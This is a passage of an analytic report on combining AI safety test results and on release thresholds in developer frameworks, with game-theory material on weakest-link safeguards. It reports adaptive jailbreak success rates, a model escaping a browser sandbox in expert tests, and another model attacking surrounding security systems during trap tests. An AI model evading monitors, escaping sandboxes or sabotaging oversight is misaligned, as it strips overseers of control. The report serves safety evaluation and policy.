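Suppose a suite consists of 20 gates, and each wrongly stops a safe model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a safe model fails at least one gate is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The suite would stop 64% of safe models if false alarms were independent across tests. The figure is lower if the same models tend to trigger false alarms on several tests, and falls to 5% if the errors overlap completely. Tests that share an automated judge may be closer to complete overlap, but a shared judge that is too lenient can also miss the same problem in every test.

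An evaluator can keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%, however the gates' false alarms overlap, by limiting each gate's rate to 0.25%. This makes each gate more likely to let an unsafe model through. Suppose a violation rate of 1% is acceptable, a rate of 2% is not, and the test has 1,000 prompts. A gate that fails a model with 16 or more violations gives a false alarm about 5% of the time and misses an unsafe model about 15% of the time. To meet the 0.25% limit, the evaluator must raise the cut-off to 21 violations, and the gate then misses 56% of unsafe models. With 2,000 prompts, the gate can meet the limit and miss only about 19%.

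Evaluators can also base gates on confidence bounds, the ends of the range that the data plausibly allow. Under one possible rule, a model fails only if its whole range is below the required score. This favors developers who run small tests, because a few items rarely prove that a model is unsafe. The opposite rule, that a model passes only if its whole range is above the required score, gives developers a reason to collect more data. It suits severe harms better, although it will stop more safe models when data are scarce.

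A system with no violations in 1,000 prompts meets AILuminate's 0.1% standard for an Excellent hazard grade, but its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper bound). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence level would take about 3,000 prompts without a violation, as it did for joint failures of safeguards.

A suite can require a minimum score, or floor, on every dimension and then rank the models that pass by their average. If Zhang and colleagues had set a floor of 20 on each dimension, Kimi-K2-Thinking and five other models would have failed on manipulation, and GPT-4o would have ranked first. A floor of 34 would have failed all 14 models. This method keeps a strong average from hiding a very weak dimension while still counting improvements on other dimensions, but someone has to justify the floor. Small tests also make it uncertain whether a model is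 above or below the floor.

### Dimensions that nobody tested

Leaving a dimension untested can make the minimum score too high, because that dimension might have scored lowest. Chance variation in the scores tends to make the minimum too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Omissions also distort averages, because averaging only the available scores is equivalent to giving each missing dimension the average of the others.

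The original AILuminate benchmark didn't include expert attackers. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* later compared 39 systems' ordinary safety grades with their grades under jailbreak attempts. Under jailbreak attempts, 35 systems got lower grades, and five of them fell from Good to Poor. Someone who knew only the ordinary grades couldn't have told which Good systems would become Poor.

Even jailbreak tests can miss weaknesses that a determined attacker could find, if the tests use fixed prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe preliminary work in which the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts in response to the model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

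Some dimensions are missing from an overall score because outsiders can't see them. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. Weak protection of the weights therefore doesn't directly affect a company's grade, even though other safeguards depend on the weights being secure.

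Companies can also keep their systems out of a comparison. MLCommons' French results list three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Naming these systems is much better than silently leaving them out, because readers might otherwise assume that the systems with published results are representative.

### Tests that measure the same thing

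When a suite includes several near-duplicate tests, its average counts the same strength or weakness several times. Zhang and colleagues describe three of the nine tests they used as measuring honesty. If honesty counts once, as the average of those three scores, instead of three times, GPT-4o rises to 76.6 and takes first place, while Kimi-K2-Thinking falls slightly to 74.4.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* reports a correlation of 0.996 across models between two of its four measures, and acknowledges that its overall score effectively counts the success rate of attacks twice. Evaluators can find and merge such pairs, but they should also examine what each test measures. Two tests may give similar results on today's models because careful developers' models do well on both, but give different results on a model with a new kind of weakness.

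Exact duplicates don't change a minimum. Near-duplicates with separate items do, because each one gives the model another chance of an unlucky score.

Tests with similar names may also measure different things. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) finds that several tests of harmful responses apply very different standards. The average unsafe score was 0.20 on JailbreakBench, which looks for harmful detail that someone could act on, and 0.97 on ForbiddenQuestions, which treats almost any answer as unsafe. The 0.97 came mainly from the scoring method, not the questions. Taking the minimum across these tests would usually identify the strictest scorer instead of the model's worst weakness.

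Some dimensions in a safety suite may not measure safety. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examines an automated audit by comparing ordinary models with versions whose safeguards researchers had removed. Three dimensions, including cooperation with human misuse, distinguished the two groups. Scores for bizarre behavior varied with the size of the model but not with its safety. If a model scored lowest on that dimension, a weakest-link rule would stop it because of a score unrelated to its safety.

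### Reporting a profile

A suite should publish the score for each dimension, along with the number of items and a range that reflects the uncertainty. It should also name the lowest dimension next to any overall figure. For the two leading models in the results from Zhang and colleagues, a short version might look like this:

| | Kimi-K2-Thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests | 74.9 | 73.6 |
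| Average with honesty counted once | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Lowest score | Manipulation, 1.1 | Manipulation, 33.3 |
| Plausible range for that score, assuming 90 items | 0.2 to 6.0 | 24 to 44 |

The table shows that the models' overall scores are close and depend on the weights, but the difference in manipulation is too large to be luck. A reader could not see this from the average or from a more elaborate single figure, such as Fourati's.

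It is also useful to see how much models differ on each aspect of safety, because the aspect that differs most may not be every model's weakest. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored six models on five aspects of safety when they acted as agents. Scores on four aspects varied by no more than about ten points between models, but scores for staying within permitted boundaries varied by 53. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on boundaries and scored lowest on supply-chain risks. The boundary scores would therefore matter most when choosing between models, but a developer improving Claude Sonnet 4.6 might start with supply-chain risks.

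Evaluation reports should list untested dimensions and results under attack alongside the scores. Tong and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts substantially changed how models ranked. Llama models that had seemed robust to direct requests became at least several times more vulnerable, while Claude models held up well. Neither an ordinary user nor a security team could use an average of the two conditions to predict how a model would behave.

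Profiles are harder to use than grades, and readers and journalists will still look for one figure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, gives the overall grades of the three leading companies early on. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on the benchmark alone, but a warning on a separate page is easy to miss. A publisher that wants a simple headline could include the worst result, as in "Good overall, Poor on indiscriminate weapons." A bookshop buying a chatbot and a regulator concerned about terrorism could then each see whether the failure matters to them.

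## Release thresholds where one category decides

Several large developers have written policies that set out in advance which results would stop them from releasing a model. These policies divide severe harm into categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds in each, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The policies differ on whether a good result in one category can make up for a bad one in another, and on whether anyone has to add the remaining risks together.

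### OpenAI's frameworks of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI planned to score each as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if every category scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It could develop the model further only if every category scored high or below.

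These commitments applied as soon as any one category rose. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities in different fields might improve at different rates, and that this rule would err on the side of safety. A model that scored high on cybersecurity and low on everything else would face the same block on release as one that scored high on all four.

Safeguards could offset capability within a category. For example, OpenAI might lower a high score to medium by limiting access to trusted users. But a low score for persuasion did not offset a high score for cybersecurity.

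OpenAI also warned that the categories were likely to interact, and that it had separated them partly for efficiency. Applying a rule to each category separately could understate the danger of a model with medium scores for both persuasion and cybersecurity, because many attacks start by tricking an employee and continue with a software exploit.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model now reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

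OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that is High in any tracked category. The exception is self-improvement, where High calls only for stronger security. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out these safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

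As in 2023, strength in one category can't offset weakness in another. Weakness can also spread between categories. OpenAI points out that a model able to act alone for long periods and evade sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control all the other risks. Strong cyber capability could therefore be a common cause of failure for safeguards against every kind of harm.

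In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no single category an automatic veto. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has four capability thresholds:

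- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI itself

Anthropic assesses the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They could approve a model that is weak in one category because the other risks are low or the benefits are large. Since Anthropic has to discuss each threat separately, readers can at least see when it has made such a trade-off, unless it redacts the relevant passage.

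Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The table of thresholds also has no separate entry for cyberattacks, the category that has caused OpenAI the most trouble this year.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's approach. It sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for AI research and misalignment. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company prepares a safety case for that level before releasing it. A good safety case for cyberattacks can't make up for a bad one for biological weapons. The framework also provides for a broader judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, but sets no numerical limit on total risk.

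In July 2025, the European Commission published the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They may proceed only if they judge each risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and the overall risk acceptable too. A developer therefore can't use a low risk in one category to excuse an unacceptable one in another. The main weakness is that developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

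OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the EU code and a California law. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which is related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

| Policy | Can strength in one category offset weakness in another? | Does anyone assess the total? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | No | Not required |
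| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, at the decision-makers' discretion | Yes, with no numerical limit |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No, for levels that need a safety case | Broad judgment, with no numerical limit |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule had its first serious test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor its every use as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time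 a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

It's hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold, because OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) describes the two-week pause in training as a response to that incident. The extra controls on Astra are better evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did.

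By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

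OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. The Critical rating had led to conditions, and OpenAI decided it had met them. Astra's results in biology or self-improvement could not have removed those conditions.

The published evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past these refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past them at least once about 59% of the time. Other layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, would still have to fail before the attacker could do harm. OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding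 security systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

### A pause over misuse filters

Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models because of a weak safeguard, not a newly dangerous capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on November 30 that the pause would last until the company could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

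Amodei's wording implies that the standard rises with the model's capability. A filter that was good enough for last year's model can become the weakest part of this year's without getting any worse. The filters' weakness was enough to hold the new models back, however well they did on other tests.

The policy did not set this standard in advance. It commits Anthropic to filters at least as robust as its first generation for chemical and biological weapons, but Amodei was describing a higher bar for stronger models. The pause shows that a company can treat one category as decisive even when its written policy allows trade-offs. But because the policy doesn't define the higher bar, outsiders will have no fixed standard for checking whether the filters are good enough when Anthropic ends the pause.

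Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve alignment. This delay is separate from the pause in general release, although CyberScoop's headline connects the delay with the release. The pause depends on the filters and has no announced end date.

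Amodei wants governments to adopt a similar rule. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports his proposal that companies should not train or release a model past certain capability thresholds unless they also make it safer and more secure. Such a rule would let safeguards offset capability, as OpenAI's does.

### A release calculation with two categories

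Because safeguards can offset capability, the category where a model is most capable isn't always the most dangerous. Suppose a developer estimates, for each of two categories over a year of use, the chance that someone would cause severe harm with the model if it had no safeguards, and the chance that all the safeguards would fail in such a case.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without safeguards | 0.30 | 0.05 |
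| Chance that all safeguards fail | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Remaining risk | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Before safeguards, the model is six times as dangerous in category A as in category B, but after safeguards, B contributes about four times as much risk as A. Halving the failure rate of A's safeguards would lower the total risk by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points for halving B's.

A policy based only on capability could lead a developer to work on the wrong category. If the threshold were a 10% chance of harm without safeguards, category A would cross it and B would not. The developer would have to keep strengthening A's safeguards even though about four-fifths of the total risk came from B. OpenAI's framework could have this problem, since its advisers may recommend no further action when a model's test results are below the High threshold.

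The developer could instead limit the remaining risk in each category to 1%. Category A would pass and B would fail. To meet the limit, A's safeguards may fail up to 3.3% of the time and B's up to 20%, so A, the more dangerous capability, still needs much better protection.

A capability threshold can serve the same purpose if the developer sets it low enough. Under a 1% limit, a category needs no safeguards only if the chance of harm without them is below 1%. Category B's chance is 5%, so it should have crossed the threshold. If the threshold is too high, a capability can do unacceptable harm without being strong enough to require safeguards.

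The ranking also depends on the estimated failure rate of A's safeguards. Suppose the developer got 2% by multiplying the failure rates of two layers that each fail about 14% of the time. If the same attacks defeat both layers, both fail about 14% of the time, and the risk in A is 4.2%, well above B's. A developer should check for such overlaps before moving staff from A to B.

This comparison assumes the two harms are equally bad. If the harm in A were ten times as large, A would have the greater expected harm, because 0.6% of ten is more than 2.5% of one.

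### Ten risks that each pass

An any-category rule can approve a model whose total risk is much too high. Suppose a model poses ten independent risks of severe harm, each with a probability of 0.5%, and the policy allows up to 0.5% in each category. Every category passes, but the chance that at least one harm occurs is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

This is almost ten times the limit for a single category. Suppose a second model has a 0.6% risk in one category and 0.01% in each of the other nine. Its total risk is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the first model's, but the any-category rule would reject it and approve the first model.

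The 4.9% figure depends on independence. If the ten harms always occurred together, the chance of any harm would be only 0.5%, but all ten would then happen at once. Expected harm avoids this complication:

Expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + … + pₙ × hₙ

Here p is the probability of each harm and h is its size. The formula holds whether or not the harms are independent, provided each h counts only the damage added by that harm. If each harm would kill 1,000 people, the expected death toll is 50 for the first model and about 7 for the second.

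The obvious remedy is to set a limit for each category and another for the total. The category limits guard against trusting the sum too much, since the developer may have badly underestimated one of its terms. The limit on the total catches many moderate risks that add up, and makes it harder to pass by redrawing categories. A developer with a 0.8% cyber risk could pass a 0.5% category limit by splitting the risk into two categories of 0.4% each, but the total would still be 0.8%.

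Risks also accumulate over successive releases. If a company releases a new model every month, and each adds an independent risk of 0.5%, the total reaches about 5.8% after a year. Reviewing each release separately wouldn't show this. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by publishing a report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. But these reports grade risk in words such as "low" and "very low," which can't be added together.

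### Aviation's single-failure rule

American and European rules for large airliners require that any failure condition that could be catastrophic be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. The rules also require that no single failure be able to cause such a condition.

Airliners historically had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one per billion flight hours. An AI developer that wanted to limit its total risk to 1% across ten categories could similarly allow 0.1% in each.

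The approach is harder to apply to AI because it needs a fairly complete list of what can go wrong. Engineers can trace how an airliner's hydraulics or electronics might fail, while new uses of a general-purpose model keep appearing after release. Unlike aircraft systems, these models also have to withstand millions of users, some of whom are looking for ways to make them fail.

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies however unlikely the failure seems. An engineer can't argue that one valve is so reliable that it needs no backup. Testing can rarely confirm such reliability, and if the estimate were wrong, nothing else would prevent a crash. The rule covers aircraft systems, while separate rules govern parts such as the wing structure, which can't simply have a spare.

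OpenAI's any-category rule lets a single bad score stop a release, while the aviation rule prohibits designs in which a single failure causes a catastrophe. Applied to safeguards, the aviation rule requires at least two layers on every route to catastrophe. Category A could fail that test if its 2% failure rate came from one excellent filter, while Category B could pass with two mediocre safeguards even though its remaining risk is higher. A developer would therefore need both the single-failure rule and a numerical limit on risk, as aviation has.

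The aviation rule also depends on correct classification. Boeing's MCAS software, which could push down the nose of a 737 MAX, acted on data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had classified a malfunction of the software as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single failures didn't apply. Faulty sensor data contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by rating a capability just below a threshold when it belongs above it.

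### Delay and lost benefits

Vetoing a release can put a developer behind its competitors. Lotz reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other. Meeting the conditions for release also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

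The public also loses benefits, and in cybersecurity some of those benefits are protection against attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. If releasing a model adds a 0.6% risk of a severe attack, but withholding it leaves a 2% risk of one that defenders could have prevented with the model's help, a policy that counts only the risk of release would choose the more dangerous option. The risk from withholding would be hard to estimate, and a developer that wants to sell the model has a reason to exaggerate it.

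Developers can reduce these losses by restricting only the dangerous use. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defenders. It still expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to security. A policy with many separate vetoes will also stop some safe models by chance, as a suite with many gates does.

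When one category blocks a release, developers can make the model safer or change the rule. Amodei is counting on them to make the model safer. CyberScoop reports that he prefers training pauses to limits on computing power because pauses give companies an incentive to build safer technology. That incentive depends on the threshold staying the same while the company works to meet it.

### Thresholds that move

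Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks shows that thresholds can move in either direction.

| Category | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Can exploit unknown flaws in all software projects | Can do so in many hardened critical systems | Easier to reach |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Includes helping anyone make a known weapon | Leaves this out | Harder to reach |
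| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked | No threshold |

The change in cybersecurity made the policy stricter. Astra's results in a browser and an operating system fit the 2025 wording much better than the 2023 requirement to break all software, although the model might still have qualified in the second way, which hardly changed. The change for biological and chemical weapons loosened the policy. A model that let an untrained person make a known weapon would have been Critical in 2023 but now counts only as High. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion risks did not meet the new definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions at the level of society.

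Anthropic has changed its policy more often, issuing five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its August *Risk Report* lists updates to two thresholds since the previous edition, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds are often vague, and testers learn which ones they can measure, so frequent revision doesn't prove that a company is weakening its rules. But a company that edits a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest.

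*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, welcomed the framework but argued that its Critical thresholds seemed too high and that the approach relied on OpenAI honoring the framework's spirit and not gaming the metrics. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In 2023, OpenAI stated that its safety advisers could not block a leadership decision, although the board could reverse one.

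A developer could reduce this conflict by fixing each threshold before testing a model and applying any looser version only to later models. It could also report results under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change affected the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Such evaluators could check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a company that can still rewrite the threshold keeps much of its control over the result.

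## Many developers and the least protected model

A company can follow its release policy exactly and still fail to prevent a harm, because a user whose request its model refuses can try another company's model. How much one developer's safeguards achieve therefore depends on other developers' safeguards. Each developer's work might reduce the danger a little, or the least protected model might determine the overall danger, making much of the other developers' effort pointless.

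### Total effort, lowest effort and best effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways people's contributions can produce a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. The amount of the good can depend on the sum of the contributions, only the smallest one, or only the largest. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of the case where the smallest contribution matters. Each resident of Anarchia, a low-lying island, builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. A rising sea floods the whole island through the lowest dike, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than the neighbors.

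Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three cases to computer systems, whose security often depends on many programmers and administrators. In Varian's model, each participant chooses an effort x to maximize

P(F) × v − c × x

Here v is what the participant gains if the system works, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and P is the chance that the system works. P rises with F, which is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts.

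For example, let P be 1 − exp(−F), so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. A unit of effort costs 1. Developer A gains 20 if the system works, and developer B gains 4.

| Rule | Chance of success if A and B decide separately | Chance that is best for A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 95% | 96% |
| Lowest effort | 75% | 92% |

Under total effort, A does all the work because A has more at stake, and B free-rides, benefiting without contributing. The same happens under best effort. Under lowest effort, B can't free-ride, since doing less would reduce B's own protection. But A has no reason to do more than B, so when B stops at 75%, A does too, although A would have chosen 95%.

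If developers' safety costs vary, a system that depends on the lowest effort becomes less reliable as more developers join, because a newcomer might have the highest costs. But a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable, because a newcomer might have the lowest costs.

### The minimum-effort game

Even 75% isn't guaranteed in this example. If A and B each expect the other to do very little, neither gains by doing more. Researchers study this problem with the minimum-effort game, in which each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 without consulting the others. In the best-known version, the payoff is

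$0.60 + $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort

The table shows the payoffs for the odd-numbered efforts.

| Own effort | Group's lowest is 1 | Group's lowest is 3 | Group's lowest is 5 | Group's lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | – | – | – |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.90 | – | – |
| 5 | $0.30 | $0.70 | $1.10 | – |
| 7 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $1.30 |

When all players choose the same number, nobody can gain by changing alone, so the game has seven such equilibria, including the four on the table's diagonal. Everyone prefers the one at 7, but choosing 7 is risky. It pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. If the others will each pick either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that they all pick 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over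 50% confident in that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% confident in each.

### How groups played the game

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, the economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had students play this game for money. Crawford (1991) gives the details in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 Texas A&M undergraduates played several rounds and normally learned only the group's lowest effort after each one. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, then the original again. Some students later played in pairs.

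| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full group, effort costs $0.10 per unit | Varied choices at first; 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Full group, effort is free | 84% chose the highest effort in the first round, and 96% reached it by the fifth |
| Full group, cost restored | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs, same partner each round | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
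| Pairs, new partner each round | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when it cost them nothing. They were afraid that someone else would choose less, and their success in the free version didn't reassure them once effort had a cost again.

Crawford's explanation is that one player can lower effort throughout a large group. If everyone has been choosing 7 and one person switches to 1, that person immediately earns more than the rest, who then have a reason to follow. In a large population that plays in random pairs, one such person affects only one partner at a time, so high effort can survive a few defections.

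*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveys the experiments that followed. Several teams saw the same collapse, in groups as small as six. But researchers found many ways to prevent it, including lowering the cost of effort, increasing the reward for success and playing more rounds. Letting players announce their intentions beforehand often helped too. In one experiment, groups began small and grew slowly, and newcomers who learned of the group's good record continued it.

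Other experiments varied what players could see, what they could promise, and whom they interacted with. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2011) let players watch each other's choices as they made them. Almost all groups reached the best outcome when everyone could see everyone else, but players who saw only their immediate neighbors did no better than those who saw nobody. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) found that players did better when they could bind themselves to their promises step by step than when they could only talk. In *Efficient coordination in weakest link games*, players could choose whom to interact with. They excluded those who made little effort, and those players then increased their effort. Total welfare was about 50% higher than when players couldn't choose.

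Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker, and they acknowledge that the field has paid little attention to how well its experiments represent the real world. Their conclusion may not apply to AI developers, whose incentives can differ from those in the experiments. Every player in these games earns most when everyone makes the highest effort, but a developer with weak safeguards may bear only a small part of the resulting harm and may attract customers who dislike refusals. If such a developer prefers weak safeguards whatever its competitors do, better communication won't persuade it to strengthen them.

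### A shared minimum for safeguards

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that the cost to an attacker of defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI reasons that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others, so improving the best-protected model further does little for the public while much less protected models are available.

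FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand, and includes only those that some developers' defenses already stop. FAR.AI emphasizes that meeting the standard doesn't necessarily make a model secure, because the standard covers a limited set of known attacks. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need more testing.

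Basing the standard on existing defenses makes it hard for a developer to object that compliance is impossible. Later developers can also copy methods that others have paid to develop, which lowers the cost of effort, and lower costs helped in the experiments. But if every developer's safeguards are too weak for a new capability, a standard based on them will be too weak as well, so FAR.AI plans to raise it over time.

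Varian's analysis suggests how such a standard could bind a developer that has little to lose. A court could set a level of due care and make anyone who falls below it pay the others' losses when the system fails. If, in the earlier example, a court required the effort that gives a 92% chance of success, B would comply rather than risk paying A's loss of 20. Making B pay after every failure, however careful B had been, wouldn't work in the lowest-effort case, because A would receive full compensation and have no reason to do its own part. A due-care level also gives everyone the same number to aim for, which the students lacked.

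A published standard without penalties gives developers only the common target. Buyers could add pressure by refusing to deal with developers that don't meet it, much as players excluded each other in the experiment. But attackers can still reach a model that governments won't buy, so exclusion protects the public only if it leads the developer to improve.

### What company policies say about competitors

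Some developers have planned for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that category. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats these conditions.

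That last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI from going below the competitor's level but allows it to come down almost that far, and a third company with the same clause could then follow. The condition about overall risk is the more important protection, and its strength depends on what OpenAI would count as a meaningful increase.

OpenAI's safety advisers also consider competitors in ordinary decisions. When they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about those models' safeguards. The framework doesn't require a public statement each time this affects the result.

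Anthropic cited competition as a central reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In July it wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

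An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on other developers. Two of them involve highly capable models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
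| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments push Anthropic's safeguards up toward its competitors', whereas OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to lower its own. But the second commitment depends on the weakest link because it requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

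Because developers need evidence, it matters whether they can see what others are doing, as it did for the players who could watch each other. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Each developer could then decide how careful to be without guessing what its competitors are doing.

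### The added risk of one more model

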